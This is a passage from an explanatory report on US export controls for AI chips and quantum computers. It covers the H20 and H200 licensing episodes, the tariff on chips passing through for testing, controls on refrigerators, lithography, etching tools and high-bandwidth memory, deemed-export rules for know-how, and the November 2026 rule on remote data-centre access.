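| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP 2,400 and density 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | density 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.2 | TPP 1,600 |

Factories that make chips to other companies' designs can count the transistors in a design but often can't tell how fast the finished product will run. In January 2025 BIS told these factories and packaging firms to presume that any chip made with advanced processes belongs in 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise. One way is to show that the designer is on an approved or authorised list. Another is for a trusted factory or packager to attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors; the A100 has about 54 billion and the H100 about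 80 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, the one place where BIS wrote future growth into the rule. In April 2026 BIS put back a transitional date in this part of the entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), and in November it made the presumption harder to overcome for designers outside the approved and authorised groups. Morrison Foerster lists no change to the TPP and density limits in the November rule.

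### The H20 and the 2025 letters

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but can read from its memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. This rate, called memory bandwidth, can matter more than arithmetic speed for inference.

Suppose a company runs a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte. The chip must read all 70 gigabytes to produce each piece of a reply. The H100 can do this about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times, so a single user gets a reply roughly a fifth faster from the H20. If many users send requests at once, one reading of the weights serves them all, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Each piece of a reply takes about 140 billion operations, so the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. (Both numbers would be lower if the calculation included the memory that each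 conversation takes up.) The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training and for serving many users cheaply, but a very good one for fast individual replies.

Inference grew more important after 2023, because developers began training models to work through many intermediate steps before answering. These models produce far more text per question, one piece at a time. The October 2023 test did not measure memory speed, so BIS could not account for this change under the published entry.

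The Trump administration dealt with the gap by writing to the companies. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The requirement also covered AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308. According to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, officials cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion of stock and purchase commitments that quarter.

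Because the limits were in letters rather than a published rule, outsiders learned them from press reports. Reuters put the limit on memory bandwidth at 1,400 gigabytes per second and reported in August 2025 that Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, had 1,398.

By then the government had changed course on the H20. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences, and in August they began granting them. President Trump said the United States would take 15 per cent of the revenue. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected this share or more, but that the government had not issued a regulation requiring it.

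The Chinese government then discouraged purchases, which held back sales for longer than Washington's ban of about three months. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, including possible remote shutdown, which Nvidia denied. Officials pressed companies to avoid the chip, and in September, according to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told large technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D as well. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement began.

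### January 2026: case-by-case review for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 and a fifth more memory bandwidth, so this was a much bigger concession than the one in July. BIS put the change into effect on 15 January 2026.

The rule changed the review policy but not 3A090. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That total covers all the working memory the chip can reach, inside or outside its package, except when the data travels over links that BIS already counts as chip-to-chip connections. A designer therefore can't get under the limit by moving memory outside the package.

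| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits are just above the MI325X's specifications. The B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200, far exceeds both limits. BIS named the H200 and MI325X as examples of eligible chips but gave no technical reason for setting the limits at 21,000 and 6,500. The simplest explanation is that officials chose the chips first and then set the numbers. The rule does not limit link speed or density, although applicants must report link speed.

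An applicant with a qualifying chip must also meet several conditions to get the review, which does not guarantee a license. BIS applies the old presumption of denial to anyone who does not meet those conditions.

The most important condition limits exports to half of what US customers have received. BIS counts both in total TPP, from the product's launch to the date of the application. If US customers have received a million H200s, the limit is 500,000, or about 7.9 billion TPP. Each product has its own limit, so sales of AMD's chip don't reduce Nvidia's allowance. The limit rises as US sales accumulate, but presumably stops rising once American buyers move to newer chips.

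BIS had already measured exports in TPP in its AI Diffusion Rule, which it later abandoned. The rule would have allowed most countries outside the closest US allies to each import chips totaling 790 million TPP over three years, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

As a side effect, the volume limit closes the route Nvidia had used since 2022. The limit is half of a chip's US sales, so it is zero for a chip made only for China. A maker therefore can't get case-by-case review for a special Chinese version of a controlled chip, however far below 21,000 it is. Nvidia could still design a chip that stays outside 3A090 altogether, as it did with the H20, but the 2025 letters restrict that approach too.

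The applicant must promise not to delay US orders and certify that its exports will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for the United States. Taiwan's TSMC makes most leading AI chips, and its capacity has been short for years, so an applicant has to argue that the capacity used for the H200's older process could not be used for newer chips.

An independent laboratory must also test every shipment in the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there, have no financial interest in the sale and have no controlling owner based in Macau or an embargoed country. It confirms that TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity are at or below the figures in the application, and may test a sample from each batch. This guards against a maker shipping better chips than it declared, but does not control how the buyer uses them.

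Customer screening is supposed to control who uses the chips. The buyer has to describe the site's physical security and how it checks the chips' users, including those who rent time on them. The exporter confirms that no military or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them, and gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone not covered by the application unless BIS agrees. Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer, and BIS has limited means of checking it inside China.

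The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a dealer in another country re-exports the same chip to China, or if a Chinese company wants it for a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a buyer inside China faces the strictest treatment. The reason may be that officials wanted every chip to pass through an American port.

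### The 25 per cent charge

Trump had said that the United States would receive 25 per cent of H200 sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the government collects this money through a tariff on imports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the testing condition requires Nvidia to bring them to the United States before sending them to China. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), an article in *The Computer & Internet Lawyer*, explains that the chips would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive for testing. The tariff and the BIS rule took effect on the same day.

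The tariff covers a narrower set of chips than the licensing policy, although Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the performance thresholds as the same. The presidential proclamation applies the tariff to chips in two ranges. The first, which includes the H200, has a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000. The second, which includes the MI325X, has a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The H100 is in neither range because its memory bandwidth is too low, so it could go to China under the same licensing policy without the tariff. The proclamation exempts chips for data centres in the United States, among other uses, so the cost falls mainly on chips passing through the country.

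The charge makes licensed chips more expensive in China, which may reduce demand slightly. It also gives the US government revenue from exports that it previously treated as a security risk.

### Arguments over the rule

BIS said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect factory capacity for American customers. In October 2022, it had sought to limit China's ability to get advanced chips at all. Capping sales to China at half of US sales volume fits the new aim because it keeps China behind on any one product. But the cap doesn't address the military uses BIS had listed, many of which need far fewer chips than a leading AI company does.

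Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia, also argued that China has a large share of the world's AI programmers, and that if they couldn't buy American chips, they would write their software for Chinese ones and Chinese chipmakers would use the income to improve. Selling chips a generation behind the best would keep Chinese programmers dependent on American technology and fund American research. This argument is reasonable if Chinese companies are free to choose their chips, but the H20 episode had already given reason to doubt that they were.

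The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, quantified the opposing case in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025). Hopper is Nvidia's name for the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20. The think tank estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power from chips produced in 2026 as China would. The range depends on whether the newest American chips are rated by their 8-bit or their 4-bit speed. With large-scale H200 exports, the advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The think tank also found that the H200 was about a third faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the leading Chinese chip, and had 50% more memory bandwidth.

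The low end of that estimate assumes very large Chinese purchases, and the rule's volume limit would prevent some of them. But even with smaller purchases, if Chinese factories can't make enough good chips, each imported H200 adds to China's total instead of simply replacing a domestic chip.

Members of Congress from both parties made a similar argument. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports on a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing held the day before the rule took effect. Lawmakers and expert witnesses did not think China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they warned that better access to American chips could speed up its AI and military programmes. The committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast, said that if Nvidia's chips were sold freely to the Chinese Communist Party, it "would likely overtake us in the AI arms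 race". Both claims can be true if a lack of chips is what holds China back.

A week later the committee voted 42 to 2 for Mast's AI Overwatch Act, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The bill would let Congress block AI chip exports to adversaries and would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for two years. Some of Trump's supporters objected to it as an attack on his authority.

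BIS estimated that the policy would bring in only about 100 more applications per year. But a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, so the number of applications doesn't show how many chips are exported.

### What BIS licensed and what reached China

In November 2026 the House committee published licensing data that agencies normally keep confidential. The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Companies had asked for more than 3.4 million, so the department approved about a quarter of the chips requested. Applications for some of the other 2.5 million may still have been pending.

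If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion, equal to that of 879,000 H100s or 5.9 million H20s. In 2024 a cluster of 100,000 H100s was among the largest in the world. If BIS kept to its volume limit, US customers must have bought at least 1.76 million of the same products.

The buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the car maker BYD (4,000). All four are on a Pentagon list of companies that the US government alleges have ties to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it astonishing that over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China went to companies on the list, and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review.

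The four companies' 272,000 chips do make up 31 per cent of the total approved, but far fewer chips had reached China. The Pentagon's list is also separate from BIS's Entity List and does not alone stop a company from getting a licence. McGuire's objection is stronger as a criticism of the rule, which excludes military users, because BIS approved large sales to companies that the Pentagon considers linked to China's military. The Commerce Department replied that its approach followed the January rule, which sets significant additional security requirements for applicants who want case-by-case review.

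Deliveries were slow. In May 2026 Reuters reported that about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that Kessler's figure for chips that had arrived covered both mainland China and Hong Kong.

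By then the main obstacle was on the Chinese side. Beijing had blocked imports of the H200, but in the summer it began to allow some under its own case-by-case licences. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and a few other Chinese companies expected similar quantities.

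Beijing also required most of each company's US-licensed allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, but the committee's documents later showed 150,000 for Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

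US and Chinese rules leave Chinese buyers few places outside the mainland to install the chips. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS can review sales there case by case. In most other places outside the mainland, BIS presumes denial for a Chinese company's data centre. A Chinese company that wants to use its full US allowance therefore needs to install chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

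James attributes Beijing's caution to its wish for independence in semiconductors and argues that the H200 came too late for Nvidia, because Chinese chips had already taken much of the market. The import licences are consistent with this, since they let the largest AI companies have some of the best available hardware while leaving most of the demand to Chinese makers. This weakens the commercial case for the American rule, because Beijing, not Chinese programmers, decides how dependent China becomes on Nvidia. Beijing's limits also mean that licensed sales have not caused the feared loss of the American lead. BIS deserves little of the credit, because it approved far more chips than China let in.

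Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or around a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May. The true number could be lower if the sales included servers and networking equipment.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a copy of the Reuters report. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next-quarter forecast. The January rule remains in force, so BIS can still license the H200 for China.

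## Controls on parts, materials, tools and know-how

A buyer that can't import an AI chip or a quantum computer can try to make one, so both regimes also cover what a maker needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this reason for chips in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024). It wrote that Chinese production was another way to obtain advanced chips, and that China's leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades.

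The case for controlling parts is at least as strong for quantum computers as for AI chips, because laboratories build many quantum computers for their own use, as the Hefei team did with Zuchongzhi 3.0. But a superconducting computer needs a refrigerator that can cool it below the temperature of outer space, and Chinese laboratories long bought theirs from European makers.

### Inputs to quantum computers

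In September 2024 BIS created six entries for physical inputs to quantum computers. The temperatures below are in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero.

| Entry | Items covered | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 3A904.a | Cooling systems rated at 600 microwatts or more at or below 0.1 K for over 48 hours | Keeping the processor cold |
| 3A904.b | Two-stage pulse-tube coolers that reach below 4 K and remove 1.5 watts or more at or below 4.2 K | The early stages of cooling |
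| 3A901.a | CMOS (conventional silicon) chips designed to work at or below 4.5 K | Control electronics close to the qubits |
| 3A901.b | Parametric amplifiers for use below 1 K, at 2 to 15 gigahertz, with a noise figure under 0.015 decibels | Reading the qubits |
| 3B904 | Wafer probers that test at or below 4.5 K and take wafers of 100 millimetres or more | Testing many devices quickly |
| 3C907, 3C908, 3C909 | Silicon with under 0.08 per cent silicon-29, or germanium with under 0.08 per cent germanium-73 | Material for spin qubits |

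None of these entries mentions qubits, so a refrigerator above the limit needs a licence or an exception whether it cools a quantum processor or a dark-matter detector. By contrast, 4A906 covers control electronics only if the maker designed them for a listed computer.

Superconducting processors run at about 0.02 K or below, and BIS noted that some other designs need less than 0.2 K. The usual machine for this is a dilution refrigerator, which contains a mixture of helium-3 and helium-4. When cold enough, the mixture separates into two layers, one rich in helium-3 and one poor in it. Helium-3 absorbs heat as it passes from the rich layer into the poor one, and pumps recirculate it so that cooling can continue without a break. The 48-hour condition probably excludes refrigerators that cool once and then have to recharge.

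A dilution refrigerator's cooling power falls roughly with the square of the temperature. One rated at 600 microwatts at 0.1 K can remove at most about 24 microwatts at 0.02 K, the temperature at which the qubits are kept. Every cable to the processor brings in some heat, so cooling power limits the number of qubits the refrigerator can serve.

BIS based the limit on the refrigerators on the market. It wrote that the weakest tend to go to basic research and the strongest to companies developing larger quantum computers, but that the distinction was not clear-cut. The limit falls in the middle of the ordinary product range. Most foreign models with a single cooling unit deliver 400 to 800 microwatts, according to Anhui News' *China's First Single‑Core High‑Cooling‑Power Dilution Refrigerator Unveiled* (2026), which reports on a Chinese model rated at 1,700 microwatts.

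Pulse-tube coolers first bring the system from room temperature to about 4 K by expanding helium gas in pulses. The entry covers only this type, not Gifford-McMahon coolers, which reach similar temperatures and are used in many hospital scanners. Gifford-McMahon coolers are an inferior substitute because they vibrate more, which disturbs qubits.

The entry for low-temperature chips covers parts that could reduce the cabling in quantum computers, a problem that gets worse as the machines grow. Ordinary chips stop working reliably at about −40 °C, so engineers keep the control electronics outside the refrigerator and run cables to the qubits. BIS described this cabling as a significant barrier to adding qubits and a source of delay. Control chips that work at 4 K could go inside the refrigerator, which would remove much of the cabling.

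Parametric amplifiers strengthen the faint microwave signals that carry the result of a measurement. The control limit is a noise figure of 0.015 decibels, which on the usual scale means that the amplifier adds about as much noise as an object at 1 K gives off. The best conventional transistor amplifiers add the equivalent of 1.5 to 2 K, so the limit separates the two kinds fairly well. But it is a weak barrier for an experienced laboratory, because engineers make parametric amplifiers from Josephson junctions, the components they also use in superconducting qubits. A team that can make good superconducting qubits can usually make the amplifiers too.

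A cryogenic wafer prober cools a whole wafer and tests each device in turn by touching it with fine needles. Without one, a laboratory has to cut the wafer into chips, mount a few of them in a refrigerator and wait a day or more for them to cool. BIS controlled the prober because faster testing speeds up development.

The enriched materials matter for spin qubits, which store a 0 or 1 in the magnetic direction of a single electron or of a "hole", the gap a missing electron leaves. About 4.7 per cent of the atoms in natural silicon are silicon-29, whose magnetic nuclei disturb the qubit. Germanium-73 does the same in germanium. The other natural isotopes of both elements have no magnetic nuclei.

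BIS wrote separate entries for the stages of the supply chain: 3C908 for enriched gases and other compounds, 3C909 for solid material such as ingots, and 3C907 for the thin layers grown on a wafer. It noted that enriched material normally travels with a certificate of its isotopic content. A customs officer can therefore compare the certificate with the limit. But researchers have published many successful experiments with silicon containing 800 silicon-29 atoms per million. That is exactly 0.08 per cent, so this grade is just outside the entry, which requires less than 0.08 per cent.

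### Which kinds of quantum computer the input controls affect

The six entries bear heavily on superconducting and spin-based machines and lightly on the rest.

| Input | Superconducting | Silicon or germanium spin | Trapped ion | Neutral atom | Photonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large refrigerators | Essential | Essential for most | Not needed | Not needed | Some designs |
| Pulse-tube coolers | Essential | Essential | Some designs | Few designs | Many designs |
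| Low-temperature control chips | Useful at scale | Useful at scale | Little use | Little use | Little use |
| Parametric amplifiers | Standard | Sometimes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Wafer probers | Useful | Useful | Little use | Not needed | Useful for detectors |
| Enriched silicon or germanium | Not needed | Essential for the best qubits | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

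Neutral-atom machines are the clearest gap in the controls. Lasers cool their atoms to millionths of a kelvin, far colder than anything in a dilution refrigerator, inside a vacuum chamber at room temperature. The lasers remove too little heat to reach the 600-microwatt limit. The Caltech team that held 6,100 caesium atoms in 2025 needed good lasers, lenses and a vacuum chamber, and the 2024 rule added no entry for general laboratory equipment of this kind.

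Makers of trapped-ion machines also cool the ions with lasers. Some chill the metal trap that holds the ions to reduce electrical noise, but a temperature of a few kelvins or more is enough. Photonic machines need cold detectors, in some cases very cold ones. In September 2026 the Finnish refrigerator maker Bluefors announced that it was developing a cryogenic prototype with Xanadu, a Canadian maker of photonic computers (Bluefors, 2026).

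All five designs can still come under the component paragraphs of 4A906. A purpose-built laser controller for a 500-atom computer could therefore need a licence, but the same maker's general-purpose laser probably would not.

This unevenness weakens the input controls, because a laboratory that can't get refrigerators can switch to quantum computers based on atoms or ions. Switching takes years and requires different specialists, so the controls still cause delay, but they hinder one approach rather than quantum computing as a whole.

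### Inputs to AI chips

BIS controls many more inputs for AI chips than for quantum technology. The chipmaking tools in ECCN 3B001 include sixteen kinds of equipment just for depositing thin films. The most important tools are for lithography and etching. BIS acknowledged in December 2024 that targeting advanced chips without restricting most trade in older ones requires more complex rules than broad controls would.

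Lithography prints a chip's pattern on a silicon wafer with light. The entry covers any of these machines with a light source of a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. That includes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which work at 13.5 nanometres and print the finest layers of the most advanced chips. For machines at 193 nanometres or longer, BIS calculates the smallest feature the machine can print:

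smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can use. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and gives a smallest feature size of about 36 nanometres. This falls within the control limit of 45 nanometres or less. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 gives about 52 nanometres, which is outside the limit.

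The entry covers an immersion machine only if it can also place a new pattern on top of an old one to within 2.4 nanometres, a measure of alignment called overlay. Overlay matters because a factory without EUV machines can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, and each exposure has to line up with the others. BIS put machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better in a separate paragraph, matching the threshold at which Dutch controls on immersion machines began.

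Etching tools cut the printed pattern into the material. In September 2024 BIS tightened its controls on two kinds of etching tools that factories need for gate-all-around transistors. A transistor is a switch whose gate turns the current on and off. In the fin-shaped transistors of chips such as the H200, the gate touches the current's path on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the path is a stack of thin silicon sheets with the gate wrapped around each one. This design saves power because it leaks less current.

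To make the stack, a factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then removes the silicon-germanium from the side and leaves the silicon sheets hanging. BIS controls dry etching tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. At that ratio, a tool that clears 20 nanometres of silicon-germanium also removes about 0.2 nanometres of silicon, roughly the width of an atom. BIS also controls etching tools that cut straight down if they have pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least twenty separately heated or cooled zones.

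BIS also created 3E905, which covers the know-how for making gate-all-around transistors, including "process recipes", the settings for each manufacturing step. It excluded chip designs and layout files, so the entry restricts chip manufacturers but not chip designers. BIS expected these transistors to help both AI and military uses, partly because chips made with them should tolerate radiation better. Like the quantum bands, this control was imposed before it was needed, since none of the Nvidia chips that BIS had restricted used the new transistors.

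BIS applies the same worldwide licence requirement to quantum parts, gate-all-around know-how, the two etching tools and the patterned masks for EUV machines, with License Exception IEC available. It requires a licence for immersion lithography tools and most other tools under the newer controls only when they go to Macau or D:5 countries.

Two smaller entries in the same package cover tools for copying chips, namely electron microscopes that can image a finished chip in great detail and software that turns the images back into a layout. BIS exempted microscopes that accept the standard wafer carriers used in factories, so the control targets reverse engineering and mostly does not affect production.

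### High-bandwidth memory

The December 2024 rule added a control on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI chip's package. BIS wrote that advanced AI models and supercomputers need the capacity and speed it provides. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, uses one number, memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

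The entry for high-bandwidth memory covers a stack if its bandwidth density is more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Each of the five stacks in an H100 delivers about 670 gigabytes per second from an area of roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of about 6. A memory chip on the RTX 4090 gaming card delivers 84 gigabytes per second from a 168-square-millimetre package, a density of 0.5. Every generation of high-bandwidth memory in production when the control was introduced was above the limit, and ordinary memory was well below it. Few thresholds in the quantum or AI chip controls separate two kinds of product as clearly.

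The control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor whose main function is computing. A Chinese chip designer could not buy these memory stacks separately without a licence, but until April 2025 a Chinese company could buy an H20 with the same kind of memory attached. To that extent, the control protects Nvidia's position in China, because rival Chinese chips need this memory and Nvidia can still supply it inside its own products when BIS allows the sale.

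In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added foreign direct product rules for certain chipmaking equipment made abroad with US technology, and for equipment containing chips that can't be made without it. Almost every modern machine contains such chips, so the rules cover a very wide range of equipment, though BIS exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries. BIS also clarified that a software key needs a licence whenever the software it unlocks does, so a supplier of chip-design programs can't avoid a licence requirement by selling a renewal code for a copy the customer already has.

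### Supplier concentration

An input control works best when few companies make the item and customers can't do without it.

| Input | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|
| Large dilution refrigerators | Bluefors (Finland), Oxford Instruments NanoScience (UK), Maybell Quantum (US) |
| Pulse-tube coolers | Cryomech (US, a Bluefors brand), Sumitomo Heavy Industries (Japan) |
| Low-temperature control chips | Intel (US), SemiQon (Finland) |
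| Parametric amplifiers | QuantWare (Netherlands), Silent Waves (France), university laboratories |
| Cryogenic wafer probers | Bluefors (Finland), FormFactor (US) |
| Enriched silicon | Rosatom (Russia), ASP Isotopes (plant in South Africa), Silex (Australia) |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Immersion lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) |
| Advanced etching tools | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
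| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |

EUV lithography is the narrowest chokepoint in either field. ASML is the only company that sells the machines, each machine needs thousands of specialised parts, and a competitor would need decades of work to build an equivalent. The memory and etching markets have about three leading suppliers each, all in the United States or allied countries.

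Among quantum technologies, refrigeration comes closest to having a single-supplier chokepoint. The Finnish company Bluefors sells three of the controlled inputs (large refrigerators, Cryomech coolers and a wafer prober) and offers a platform for more than 1,000 qubits. But several smaller firms also make refrigerators, and the physics has been in textbooks since the 1960s. Enriched silicon is the weakest chokepoint, because Russia has long been a major source and its government has no reason to help the United States keep it from China.

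A leading chip factory has hundreds of tools and needs a steady flow of spare parts and visits from the makers' engineers, so cutting these off hurts even a factory that already has its machines. A quantum laboratory may need only a few refrigerators, which can run for a decade or more. Those that Chinese laboratories bought before 2024 still work, and the controls mainly affect the next, larger generation of models.

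### Know-how and the people who have it

Both regimes control technical knowledge as well as goods. For quantum computers, 4E906 covers the know-how for developing or producing qubit devices, control components and measurement devices, and 3E901 covers the know-how for refrigerators, amplifiers and other inputs. Under the deemed-export rule, an American company may need a licence to share this knowledge with a foreign employee.

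BIS limited the requirement to people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a D:1 or D:5 country, such as China. A physicist who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The regulations generally do not cover research that a university intends to publish, so the requirement mainly affects companies and proprietary projects.

BIS then waived the requirement for most of the people it would have affected. It reasoned that the United States trains too few quantum specialists of its own, that temporary residents earn more than half of the quantum-related degrees American universities award, and that employers abroad were becoming more attractive, partly because of uncertainty about US immigration policy. BIS said that requiring licences for staff from China and other countries in groups D:1 and D:5 would be "devastating" to progress in the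 field.

The waiver is a general licence, which employers can use without applying. It lets them share controlled quantum software and technology with staff from D:1 and D:5 countries, including new hires, as long as those staff are not on the Entity List or a similar list. The American Institute of Physics reported that it excludes people who work for a company headquartered in a D:1 or D:5 country. The article quotes Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer and former senior Commerce official, who called the policy "a sophisticated approach" that avoided harming US and allied companies without creating a complete exemption.

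In return, eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports* requires employers to report by 1 February each year on the previous year's releases. The report describes the technology and gives the same personal information as a deemed-export application. When someone who had access leaves, the employer must tell BIS within 30 days and say, if it knows, whether the person is moving to a job in a D:1 or D:5 country. BIS can require a licence for a particular person's continued access.

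These reports let BIS see who is learning what, but do little to stop the knowledge from leaving. A departure report can arrive after the employee has flown home. An engineer would still need a licence to take controlled files to China or use them there, but nobody can check what the engineer remembers. BIS accepted this risk because it thought losing the engineers would do more harm.

BIS also asked whether it should withdraw the general licence, how many employees would then need individual licences, which countries they came from, and whether companies would move research abroad. COGR, an association of American research universities, supported matching US rules to those of allies and welcomed BIS's effort to limit the burden, but worried about a separate deemed-export policy for quantum technology. QED-C, an American quantum industry consortium, responded to the question about withdrawing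 the licence in its *Commerce Control List* and discussed how BIS could protect national security without deemed-export licensing.

The general licence is very probably still in force. The reporting section, which would have no purpose without the licence, was in the regulations on 11 June 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote computing amended ten parts of the regulations, but not Part 736, which contains the licence.

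BIS was stricter about gate-all-around know-how and more lenient about the etching tools. The table shows what the September 2024 rule requires before an employer in the United States can share each kind of know-how with a Chinese citizen.

| Know-how | On staff by 6 September 2024 | Hired later |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers and inputs | No individual licence | No individual licence, but annual reports |
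| Gate-all-around transistors | No individual licence, but annual reports | Individual licence |
| The two controlled etching tools | No licence | No licence |
| Metal printers | No individual licence | Individual licence |

One reason BIS gave for trusting chip companies with their existing staff was that they already protect commercially valuable information by limiting access, vetting employees and requiring non-disclosure agreements. The complete exemption for etching tools continued one that BIS created in October 2023. For metal printers, BIS wrote that it lacked comparable information about the workforce, so it imposed the requirement. Quantum physicists and metal-printing engineers were therefore treated differently partly because the quantum industry had explained its staffing to BIS and the metal-printing industry had not.

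For chips, BIS has put more pressure on Americans working with China than on Chinese citizens working in the United States. Its October 2022 rule required US citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips in China, even if no American goods or technology were involved. Within days, American toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese factories, and ASML told its US employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The 2024 quantum controls contain no such restriction, so an American physicist can generally take a job in a Chinese quantum laboratory without a BIS licence, provided they bring no controlled technology.

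## Remote use of controlled machines

A Chinese company can use a controlled machine without importing it by renting time on one in another country, sending its programs and data over the internet, and downloading the results. For an AI developer, the most valuable result is a trained model, and the weights of even a very large one fit on a portable drive. A company that rents a quantum computer gets back a list of measured 0s and 1s.

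### The law before November 2026

US export rules control goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents computing time receives none of these. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its rules don't cover such rentals, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners ran on an American server, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

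Two other sets of rules limited this freedom. US Treasury sanctions can forbid services as well as goods, so an American cloud company could not serve most customers in Iran or North Korea. In May 2025 BIS warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if they knew the provider would use them to train AI models for a Chinese firm's weapons or military-intelligence work.

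Ordinary commercial renting was still allowed. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt needed a licence to buy one H200, but it could generally rent thousands from a German company. Firms such as Megaspeed International built a business on this difference, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*. Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

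BIS did little to discourage remote use in the first half of 2026. In its guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules that they could keep using the chips they had.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send AI chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the sender knows that the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The same requirement applies if a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS reviews applications case by case.

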